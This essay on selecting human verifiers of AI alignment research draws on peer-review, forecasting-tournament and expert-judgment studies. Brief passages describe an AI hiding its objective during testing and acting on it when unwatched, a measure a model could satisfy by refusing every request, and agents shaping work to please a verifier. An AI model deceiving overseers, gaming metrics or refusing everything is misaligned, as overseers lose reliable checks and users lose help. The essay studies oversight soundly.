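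Scores from close specialists predicted a proposal's success, but scores from reviewers outside its specialty did not. When a specialist's score was one step worse on a five-step scale, the project went on to have 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over funding decisions, but their scores were no better at predicting success than other reviewers' scores.

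However, specialists made larger errors on average than other reviewers. They were usually right when they disliked a proposal, but they often overrated those they liked. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that specialists may exaggerate the importance of their own field or promote it deliberately. An interpretability researcher might be the best person to rank a laboratory's interpretability projects but a poor choice to set the budget for interpretability.

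The correction assumes that a reviewer's workload affected which proposals got money but was unrelated to the proposals' quality, which is hard to check. The foundation also didn't assign proposals to reviewers at random, so specialists may have received proposals that were easier to predict. Another reason for caution is that the Norwegian funders' specialists disagreed with one another more than other reviewers did. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* describes a better-designed experiment, which randomly assigned proposals to reviewers between December 2025 and January 2026 and measured the reviewers' prediction errors.

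### Leading a team of agents

Someone directing AI agents can question them and change course, whereas grant reviewers choose a project and then leave it alone. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested a simple form of this. In the study, 249 people each led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three GPT-4o followers. The teams solved puzzles such as finding the cause of a machine's breakdown. Every member held some clues that nobody else had, and followers could talk only to the leader. The leader had to collect the followers' clues and give a probability for each of five possible answers.

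Because the researchers assigned human followers at random, a leader whose teams kept doing well was probably contributing to their success. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and those one standard deviation below solved 10%. Leaders' scores with AI teams correlated with their scores with human teams at 0.67, or 0.81 after adjusting for measurement error. The adjustment implies that each set of six puzzles had a reliability of about 0.83, far higher than that of a single peer reviewer.

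Part of the correlation comes from some people being better at puzzles or typing faster. After Weidmann and colleagues accounted for this, the correlation fell to 0.52, or 0.69 with the adjustment. The best predictor of a leader's overall contribution was how well they solved similar puzzles alone. Scores on tests of fluid intelligence, recognising emotions in faces and assigning imaginary workers to tasks also predicted success, but age, gender, ethnicity and education did not. Successful leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, but did not write more words.

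People who overestimated their own performance were more eager to lead AI teams, so a laboratory that relied on volunteers might choose the wrong people. Testing people with AI followers cost $23 per person, compared with $114 with human followers, and needed no supervision.

The puzzles cover only a small part of direction-setting. The experimenters supplied the problem, the possible answers and the scoring, so leaders mainly had to collect and combine information. GPT-4o is also far behind current agents. Weidmann and colleagues have not yet checked whether the test predicts success in real jobs. The test's most useful feature for a laboratory is that each person leads several comparable teams, so a single lucky project can't decide the result.

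In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated more to an AI when they believed it was accurate, but they typically revised that belief only about half as much as the evidence justified. General trust in automation affected how much they delegated, but knowledge of AI had no reliable effect. The tasks were short, such as correcting grammar and answering questions about images. If research leads are equally slow to revise their beliefs, they will withhold work that agents have learned to do and leave agents too long on work they do badly.

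*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) uses a design closer to research. All participants work with the same agent on the same data-science task, and the experimenters record how much of each decision a person keeps rather than leaving to the agent, and what people notice in a flawed plan. A laboratory could use the same exercise to test how well candidates set directions before any research begins. It would give them several plans for agents, some with a measure that a model could score well on by refusing every request.

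## What forecasting tournaments show about who judges well

If a laboratory scored candidates on only a few such plans, the top scorers might just be lucky. The best evidence on separating skill from luck comes from forecasting tournaments, which have scored thousands of people on hundreds of questions. Entrants estimate the probability that clearly defined events will happen by a fixed date, and the organisers score everyone with the same rule, usually the Brier score.

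Forecasts made outside tournaments are hard to check. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, and that people whose predictions fail often argue that the event almost happened or is still on its way. Tournaments prevent both problems by requiring a numerical probability that an event will happen by a set date.

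The large number of questions matters just as much, because a single question can make the less skilled group look better. In September 2011, one tournament asked whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had happened before, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. On a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), trained teams scored 1.44, while untrained people working alone scored 1.31.

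### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate forecasts of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs.

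*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, during which 199 questions closed. The project had 2,246 forecasters in the first year and 1,648 in the second. IARPA chose the questions, which stayed open for about three months on average. Forecasters could update their answers until a question closed. They earned $150 to $250 a year regardless of accuracy, but leaderboards showed who was doing best.

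The project also ran experiments on its own volunteers. It randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without a short training module. After the first year, it took the five best forecasters from each of its 12 experimental groups, roughly the top 2%, and put these 60 people into five elite teams. It called them superforecasters. The table shows average Brier scores in the second year, by when in a question's life people made their forecasts:

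| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

These scores add up the errors on both outcomes, so they are twice as large as in the version of the Brier score used earlier. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.50. The superforecasters were more accurate in a question's first week than trained teams were in the middle weeks, when more news was available.

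### Why their scores should have fallen

People who come top of a contest have usually been both skilled and lucky. The skill will still be there next time but the luck probably won't, so their next scores tend to be closer to average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If scores in two years correlate at r, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average, then:

expected second score = r × first score

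Superforecasters were the top 2% of forecasters in their first year, which on a normal curve puts their average score about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If forecasting were pure luck, scores in one year would not correlate with scores in the next, and the superforecasters would have been average in their second year. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 across all forecasters. That correlation predicts an average second-year score for the superforecasters of about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is still very good but clearly lower.

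*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2015) reports that the superforecasters kept up their accuracy two years in a row. Some of the experts the project asked before the results came in had expected them to fall back.

According to Kokotajlo, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. This is surprisingly high, because if scores followed a normal curve, a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 would leave only about 27% of the top 2% in the top 2% a year later.

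Working in elite teams may account for much of the difference. Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question and answered 95 questions in the year, while forecasters in ordinary teams made 1.6 and answered 61. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that they were also more likely than others to share news and question their teammates. They had just learned that they were the best, which may have made them work harder.

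The project moved all its top forecasters into elite teams, so it had no comparison group of equally good forecasters who stayed where they were. Tetlock and colleagues accept that they can't tell how the superforecasters would have done without the label, or how ordinary forecasters would have done with it. The superforecasters' performance didn't fall, which shows that the combination of selecting people, labelling them superforecasters and putting them together worked. But this result overstates how well a good record alone predicts the next year's performance. The 0.65 figure is a better guide to that.

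### How long a record has to be

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied the 743 people who had taken part in both years of the tournament and made at least 30 predictions. To allow for some people choosing easier questions, they compared each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. They picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had answered only about 15 each. The best 100 stayed well ahead of the worst 100 on the remaining 174 questions.

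The reliability of a forecaster's average score was 0.88, over an average of 121 questions. Working backwards with the Spearman–Brown formula gives rough figures for shorter tests:

| Questions answered | Approximate reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.60 |
| 121 | 0.88 |

A short record is therefore enough to separate the top of a large group from the bottom, as the early comparison did, but not to rank five decent candidates. Even these figures somewhat overstate individual skill, because some of the consistency comes from lasting differences in working conditions, namely whether people worked in teams and whether they had been trained.

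### What good forecasters have in common

Mellers, Stone and their co-authors gave the volunteers about two hours of tests before the tournament and then recorded how they worked. The table gives correlations with accuracy, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means better forecasts:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question (updating) | 0.49 |
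| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Fluid reasoning (a pattern-completion test) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge, two tests combined | 0.22 |
| Training | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 |

Actively open-minded thinking is the habit of considering evidence that goes against one's own view. People rated themselves on it by agreeing or disagreeing with seven statements, and this reliance on self-rating may be one reason the correlation is so low. Job candidates would also know which answers sounded better.

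The main measures of ability, working conditions and behaviour together explained about 41% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy (a multiple correlation of 0.64). The tests of reasoning, knowledge and open-mindedness that forecasters took beforehand explained only about 10% (a multiple correlation of 0.31). Both figures would be lower on new data, because the researchers fitted the weights for each measure to these same forecasters.

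Past accuracy is a better predictor than any of these tests. One year's scores have a correlation of 0.65 with the next year's and explain about 42% of their variance, roughly as much as all the other measures together. Intelligence tests are a reasonable start for people who have no record yet. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared psychological traits measured before a later tournament and found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy.

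The 0.49 for updating depends on how accuracy was scored. The researchers averaged accuracy over all the days a question was open, so someone who came back in the last week could use news that others had ignored. When they scored only people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other relationships remained strong. Frequent updating is therefore a sign of someone who keeps up with the evidence, but it is little guide to how good their first impression is. It should matter more for directing a long project than for giving a single verdict on a finished paper.

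The evidence on whether practice improves accuracy is mixed. People who attempted more questions were not more accurate. But the correlation between fluid reasoning and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, which is consistent with practice helping people with lower test scores catch up. The researchers did not assign anyone to practise more, so other explanations are possible.

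All the volunteers had a degree, and as a group they did well on the tests. On three questions about numbers, for example, between 86% and 93% answered correctly, and a test that nearly everyone passes can't separate people. Test scores might predict accuracy better in the general population, but a laboratory's candidates would probably be at least as similar to one another as these volunteers were, so the low correlations are more relevant to choosing verifiers.

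### Working in teams

The project assigned people to teams at random, so being in a team caused the members' better scores. In the second year, untrained people in teams had Brier scores 17% lower in a question's first week than untrained people working alone, and 38% lower in its last week. Team members shared articles, explained their reasoning and criticised one another's. Those who commented more tended to be more accurate.

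Seeing other people's forecasts was much less useful than talking with other forecasters. In the first year, some volunteers worked alone but could see how everyone else's forecasts were distributed. Among volunteers without training, this group's last-week score was 0.30 (lower is better), compared with 0.31 for people who worked alone without seeing the distribution and 0.22 for people in teams.

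Teams also received instructions on keeping high standards of evidence and giving constructive criticism, so this was an effect of well-organised discussion. In the TASTE experiment, by contrast, about four minutes of discussion per proposal did not improve alignment researchers' agreement with an outside pair. The forecasters had months to talk and could share new facts as they emerged.

### Less noise, less bias or more information

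A forecaster can improve in different ways, and they call for different remedies. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divide the causes of error in the project's forecasts into bias, noise and missing information. They illustrate these with people forecasting whether two coin tosses will both land heads, which has a 25% chance:

- Someone who learns the result of the first toss has information, and correctly moves to 50% or 0%.
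- Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time has a bias, and says 36%.
- Someone who hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one also moves to 50% or 0%, but this movement is noise.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. The table shows how much each kind of improvement lowered the Brier score, as a share of the first group's score:

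| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals and untrained teams | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 24% | 15% | 8% |

Noise reduction contributed most to accuracy gains in every comparison, even for the training module, which was designed to correct biases. Satopää and his co-authors estimate that removing all noise would have cut the Brier score by about half. Removing all bias would have cut it by about a quarter, as would supplying all the missing information.

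Noise in this model is broader than inconsistency. It would include a verifier consistently scoring papers by how polished the writing is, if polish is unrelated to soundness. A laboratory would need to know which papers were sound to measure this kind of noise.

The model could also count real patterns as noise if it doesn't represent them. It recovered the true values well when the researchers tested it on simulated data, but they accept that they can't completely rule out this error for real forecasts.

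Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. If noise is the main problem, averaging the judgments of a panel of ordinary verifiers could therefore provide some of the benefit of exceptional ones, as long as the panel's members don't share the same bias.

### A test that takes an hour

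The Good Judgment Project took most of a year to find its superforecasters. Mark Himmelstein and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute have developed a one-hour test for the same purpose. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that scores on it explain 75% of the variance in people's accuracy in forecasting a wide variety of events.

The test combines short puzzles with real forecasting questions. For the questions, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, explain that people give five increasing numbers, which together show how likely they think different outcomes are. An article in the newsletter Telling the Future, also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, describes the puzzles in an earlier version. They tested whether people could:

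- continue a pattern
- reason about probabilities
- avoid treating 9 in 100 as more than 1 in 10 because 9 is the larger number
- revise a probability correctly after new evidence
- apply a given rule for choosing between options

The puzzles alone explained about 40% of the variance in that version, and the whole test explained more than 60%. Sensitivity to base rates (how common something is in general) and the ability to revise probabilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers accounted for general intelligence.

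The forecasting questions still take a month or more to resolve. Tetlock, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024) developed a version that avoids this wait by using only cognitive tests. It adjusts the choice and number of tests for each person to get the most information in the least time.

These percentages are far higher than the 10% that the Good Judgment Project's tests explained. The new puzzles may be better, but the people taking them probably also differed more. In a related study by some of the same researchers, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online, aged 17 to 84. A laboratory's candidates would be much more alike. If their scores varied half as much as those of the test's original sample, the formula used earlier for funded grants gives:

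| | Variance explained, original sample | Variance explained, more similar candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles alone | 40% | about 14% |
| Whole test | 75% | about 43% |

The 14% is close to the project's 10%. So the puzzles might help a laboratory narrow a large and varied pool of applicants, but they would probably be much less useful for ranking its current researchers.

The test is also better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, according to the newsletter's account of the earlier version. In the latest version, two-thirds of known superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a laboratory that considered only the top quarter would have turned away the other third. And if superforecasters were 2% of a pool, they would make up only about 5% of those who passed:

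(0.02 × 2/3) / 0.25 = 0.05

Yet the top 20% of people who took the test forecast about as accurately as the superforecasters. This is puzzling if superforecasters are a tiny elite. One possible reason is that much of their advantage in the tournament came from months of effort and from their teammates, neither of which is part of an hour-long test taken alone.

### Superforecasters and subject experts

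Superforecasters have a reputation for beating specialists. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of Superforecasting* reports that superforecaster teams were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. If generalists can outperform specialists, a laboratory might do better to hire superforecasters as verifiers than alignment researchers.

The volunteers' lead over the intelligence analysts could have come largely from how their forecasts were combined. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market inside the intelligence services, while the project used statistical methods to combine its volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records and then moving the result closer to 0% or 100%. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that these methods alone improved accuracy by about 35% over a simple average. *Comparing top forecasters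 and domain experts* concludes that the evidence supports at most a small advantage for top forecasters, and that expertise may matter more in machine learning.

Being labelled a top forecaster in one tournament doesn't guarantee winning another. The same review gives the example of Foretell, a tournament on technology and security policy, where one team finished with a relative Brier score four times as good as that of the official team of top forecasters.

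In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more direct test of judgment about AI, asking 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to predict events related to threats to humanity, including progress in AI. Some of the questions have since been settled, and the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups on the short-term questions as a whole. But both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters.

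The experts did better on AI, but their four results are weaker evidence than they may seem because all four depended on how fast AI would improve. Anyone who expected rapid progress would have done well on all of them. The superforecasters may have been in the habit of expecting slow change, which works well in politics, where most things change slowly, but failed on questions about the pace of change itself. It is more worrying for a laboratory that both groups made the same mistake.

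### From world events to research

World events and research papers differ in several ways that could affect who judges them well. The first is how soon a judgment can be checked. The project's questions were usually settled within months, and its volunteer forecasters saw their scores whenever a question closed. Kokotajlo notes that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so after five or ten. A verifier who predicts the result of next week's experiment is in a similar position to those forecasters, but many verdicts about safety can't be scored that soon, if ever.

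Base rates are also easier to find in politics than in research. A forecaster can look up how often leaders lose office or how often ships clash in a disputed sea. Verifiers could use base rates too if their laboratory recorded them. Suppose 5 in 100 papers have a serious flaw, and an automated checker flags 60% of flawed papers and 20% of sound ones. Out of 100 papers, it will flag 3 flawed ones and 19 sound ones, so a flagged paper has only about a 14% chance of being flawed. People who do well on the Forecasting Proficiency Test should be good at this kind of reasoning. But nobody has a record of how often safety tests that worked on small models failed on much more capable ones.

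Knowledge of the subject probably matters more in verifying research than it did in the tournament, where political knowledge and intelligence predicted accuracy about equally well. Volunteers could fill many gaps in their knowledge by reading the news, but it is much harder to learn in an afternoon how to tell whether an interpretability experiment has the right control. Good forecasters tended to do well across regions and types of question, but all the questions were about politics and economics.

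A laboratory could measure how much forecasting skill transfers to reviewing research by giving the same researchers the Forecasting Proficiency Test and a set of papers with deliberately inserted flaws. The study would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, so several laboratories might have to run it together.

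## When experience produces good judgment

Few laboratories have test scores for their staff, so most would probably choose verifiers by seniority, publications and reputation. This makes sense if years of research teach people to judge research. Experience produces excellent judgment in some occupations, but in others it mostly makes people more confident.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

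In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) examined what separates these occupations. They had started with opposite views of expert intuition. As a young man, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he remained sure he could tell who would do well even after the training school's statistics showed that the assessments were nearly worthless. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually considered only one plan and rarely needed another. Other researchers in his tradition had studied nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive.

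Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

- The environment has to be regular, so that some cues reliably go with some outcomes, even if nobody can name the cues.
- The expert needs enough chance to learn the cues, through long practice with fast and clear feedback.

"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" treats intuition as recognition, in which a cue brings back something stored in memory. One of its examples is nurses who could detect infections in premature infants but at first couldn't explain how they knew. Interviews about particular cases revealed the cues they used, some of which were missing from the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

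A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their bets pay off over time. Share prices lack this regularity because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. One early twentieth-century doctor often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Kahneman and Klein call environments with such misleading feedback "wicked", a term from the psychologist Robin Hogarth.

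### Where experts do well and badly

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that psychologists disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different ones. Those who found flawed judgment had mostly looked at fields such as clinical psychology, and those who found skill had looked at fields such as physics. In his theory, competence depends on knowledge, personality, cognitive skills and decision strategies, but also on having a suitable task. He sorted occupations by how well experienced people performed, then looked for features that their tasks had in common:

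| | Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Livestock and soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| What they judge | Mostly things, which stay the same | Mostly behaviour, which changes |
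| Type of problem | Predictable, repeated, easy to split into parts | Unpredictable, unique, hard to split |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable |
| Tools | Objective analysis and decision aids | Mainly subjective analysis |

Personnel selectors are in the right-hand column, so a laboratory that picks verifiers by interview relies on a kind of judgment with a poor record.

The features tend to occur together, so the lists can't show which matters most. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and poor at others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but do much worse at recognising signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm in most professions. If they are right, the same person can judge some parts of alignment research well and others badly, so verifiers need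 to be assessed on each task separately.

### Which alignment tasks meet the conditions

Nobody has measured how alignment researchers' skill grows with experience on different tasks. How the tasks work still gives some idea of where it could grow:

| Task | Regular cues | Feedback | Conditions met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging an experiment | Many | Minutes to days, usually clear | Mostly |
| Predicting an ablation | Some, often weak | Hours to days, clear | Partly |
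| Judging a threat model | Unknown | Years, if ever | No |
| Judging a safety case | Unknown for the case as a whole | Rare and misleading | No |

Debugging comes closest to firefighting. A researcher who suspects that test questions leaked into the training data can remove them, train again and see whether the score falls. Somebody who does this every week for years should get good at it. The main weakness in the feedback is that people look hardest for bugs when a result disappoints them, so they may learn much less about the bugs that make results look better.

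An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much it contributed. The results must be somewhat predictable, since a model trained by Wen, Si and colleagues could usually pick the better of two methods in a similar task. But their human experts did no better than chance. One possible reason is that researchers rarely write down a prediction before running an experiment, and afterwards the result seems obvious. Another is that the cues are weak, which gives mechanical rules an advantage over people because rules apply the same cues in the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between human judgment and mechanical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

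A threat model describes how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. For example, the system might hide its real objective in testing and act on it once people stop watching. If a laboratory takes precautions and nothing happens, the precautions may have worked or the threat model may have been wrong. Researchers can test some of the steps, such as whether a system behaves differently when it has evidence that nobody is monitoring it, but this gives them very little feedback about how likely the whole sequence is.

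Feedback on safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, is misleading as well as slow. If one in ten deployments that rest on an unsound safety case leads to a visible incident, a verifier who approves five unsound cases has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no incident, and would then probably become more confident. Verifiers may also create their own confirming evidence, as the doctor with unwashed hands did, because agents trained on a verifier's approvals will produce more and more work that seems to confirm that verifier's standards.

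Even good habits can fail when conditions change. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding, which made experience of ordinary fires a poor guide. Verifiers who learned to spot errors in human-written papers may be similarly misled by AI-written ones.

A verifier's confidence does little to reveal these limits. Professionals often carry confidence over from tasks they do well to tasks they do badly, and Kahneman and Klein found no internal sign that distinguishes a skilled intuition from a mistaken one. People feel confident when the evidence is consistent, even if it is weak and repetitive. Bowkis and colleagues' ten reassuring papers would therefore make a verifier feel confident, even though they all depend on one theory.

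### Tetlock's political experts

Judging a threat model has much in common with forecasting politics, which Philip Tetlock studied for many years before his work on superforecasters. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reports the results. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, on questions such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same.

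In Tetlock's study of expert political judgment, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) write in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that neither qualifications nor access to classified information separated the better experts from the worse. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that knowledge of the subject raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

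Style of thinking did affect accuracy. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs, after an ancient Greek line about the hedgehog that knows one big thing. They applied a single idea to many subjects and often called events certain or impossible. The other group, the foxes, combined ideas from different sources, spoke in probabilities and changed their minds more readily. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. Hedgehogs did clearly worse than random guessing, while foxes beat it and sometimes beat the more-of-the-same rule, though not by much.

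An alignment researcher who explains every result with the same theory of how models behave would be a hedgehog, and a risky choice to assess a safety case. It is less clear how a laboratory should screen for this. In the later Good Judgment Project, people's ratings of their own open-mindedness barely predicted their accuracy. A laboratory may learn more from reading candidates' explanations of their verdicts, and checking whether they ever argue against themselves, than from a questionnaire.

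Kahneman and Klein think the experts failed because long-term political forecasting is impossible. Superforecasters succeeded on questions that usually closed within months, which is consistent with this view and suggests that the time horizon matters more than the subject. A researcher could make useful predictions about next month's experiment but be no better than a well-informed outsider at predicting what AI systems will be like in ten years.

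### Reputation among colleagues

A laboratory could ask researchers which of their colleagues have the best judgment. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether such ratings predict performance, using 123 experts at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. They worked in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity, and ranged from novices to people with decades of experience. Each gave a short account of their career, then rated from 0 to 10 how well they and everyone else would do on a test of five to ten factual questions from their field, on matters such as unpublished experimental results. They answered alone, discussed their answers in most of the workshops, and answered again.

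People largely agreed about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated with other people's ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most of them had just met and each had spoken for about a minute. The ratings followed years of experience fairly closely but accuracy much less so. In this table, a positive number in the last two columns means that highly rated people were more accurate:

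| Workshop | People rated | Ratings and years of experience | Ratings and accuracy, first answers | Ratings and accuracy, second answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 0.51 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

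Burgman and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that status can't identify the accurate people. None of the correlations with accuracy is statistically significant, but the workshops were small and most of the correlations are positive. Combined and weighted by size, they come to about 0.19 for the first answers and 0.18 for the second, with a margin of error of about 0.2. A test of five to ten questions is also a noisy measure of skill. If these questions were as informative as the Good Judgment Project's, a correlation of 0.19 with test scores would mean one of about 0.3 with underlying skill. Reputation may therefore be somewhat useful, but a laboratory that relied on it would often pick the wrong person.

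Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average answer was usually at least as accurate as its most highly rated member's answers. The comparison favors the group, because they took the average after discussion and the top member's answers before it. Discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops.

Colleagues' opinions of a person's judgment might be more useful when they have seen its results. Researchers in Klein's tradition often identify expert fire commanders by asking other firefighters, who have seen which commanders' fires spread. Alignment researchers who have debugged code together have similar evidence about one another's debugging skill, but hardly any about who judges safety cases well.

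### What predicts a good reviewer

Journals have tried to predict from a CV who will write good reviews. The largest study of this comes from *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where editors rate every review from 1 to 5. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with the ratings of their 2,856 reviews. The background data covered academic rank, years since training, degrees in statistics or epidemiology, courses in critical appraisal, leadership of funded research and several kinds of committee work.

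Most of these made no clear difference once the researchers had accounted for the others. The table gives the exceptions as odds ratios, where a number above 1 means that people with the trait wrote better reviews:

| Trait | Acceptable or better, against unacceptable | Excellent, against merely satisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Working at a university-run hospital | 1.85 | 1.42 |
| Experience reviewing grants | 1.89 | No clear effect |
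| Membership of a journal's editorial board | No clear effect | 1.79 |
| Membership of a research ethics board | 0.60 | 0.72 |

These effects are smaller than they look. If 92% of reviews by people without grant experience were acceptable, an odds ratio of 1.89 would raise the figure to about 96%. Together, all the traits predicted review quality barely better than guessing, with an area under the curve of 0.52 for acceptable reviews and 0.53 for excellent ones.

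Callaham and Tercier also summarise four earlier studies. In 1998, Nick Black and colleagues examined reviews of 420 manuscripts at the *BMJ*. The only predictors of better reviews were being under 40 and having training in epidemiology or statistics, which together explained 2% of the variance in quality. Academic posts, publications, editorial board membership and time spent on the review did not predict quality. At the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, the reviewers with the highest status wrote the smallest share of good reviews and most often refused to review. At a radiology journal, reviewers' scores fell with age, most sharply around 60.

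A result that looks much stronger comes from Evans, McNutt and Fletcher (1993), *The characteristics of peer reviewers who produce good-quality reviews*. They estimated that a reviewer had an 87% chance of writing a good review if the reviewer was under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor personally and did not know who wrote the paper. With none of these characteristics, the chance was 7%. But only 4% of reviewers had all four, and whether a reviewer knows who wrote the paper depends on the journal's procedure. Editors may also have known these reviewers because they had done good work before, in which case the useful information was their record.

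The finding about younger reviewers comes up repeatedly, although in Callaham and Tercier's data it was clearest before they accounted for other traits. Younger people may have more time and more reason to impress an editor, so the finding probably doesn't mean that judgment declines after 40. A laboratory that makes verification part of a senior researcher's paid job might not see the same pattern.

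All these studies measure what editors thought of a review, which is only loosely related to whether the reviewer found the errors. An editor could prefer a thorough, polite review that missed a fatal flaw to a short one that caught it.

### The case for experience

Despite these results, a verifier of alignment research has to know the field to notice that an effect is implausibly large, that a supposedly new method appeared three years ago, or that a model of that size couldn't have learned the task from so little data. Kahneman and Klein consider it a mark of real expertise to recognise when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern. Even the researchers in the TASTE experiment sometimes didn't know about relevant earlier work, and a newcomer would presumably have missed more of it.

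Specialists may also judge work more harshly. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) describes an earlier blinded experiment in which grant reviewers gave harsher scores to applications closer to their own work. Gallo and colleagues suggest that specialists may notice different strengths and weaknesses.

But familiarity with a field can make people too optimistic. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers gave a replication at least a 75% chance of success in 63% of forecasts within their specialty and 51% of forecasts outside it. Both sets of forecasts were less accurate than always answering 50% would have been. Brier scores were slightly worse within their specialty (0.61) than outside it (0.52), though this difference could be due to chance.

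Most of these studies also compare experts with other experts. The emergency-medicine journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly did badly, and only 7% of the reviews in the study were unsatisfactory. This restriction of range would hide much of the value of experience, as it does with grant scores. Tetlock's results are also compatible with knowledge being useful. Gardner and Tetlock think its value for political forecasting levels off at about what an attentive reader of a good newspaper knows, which is well above knowing nothing.

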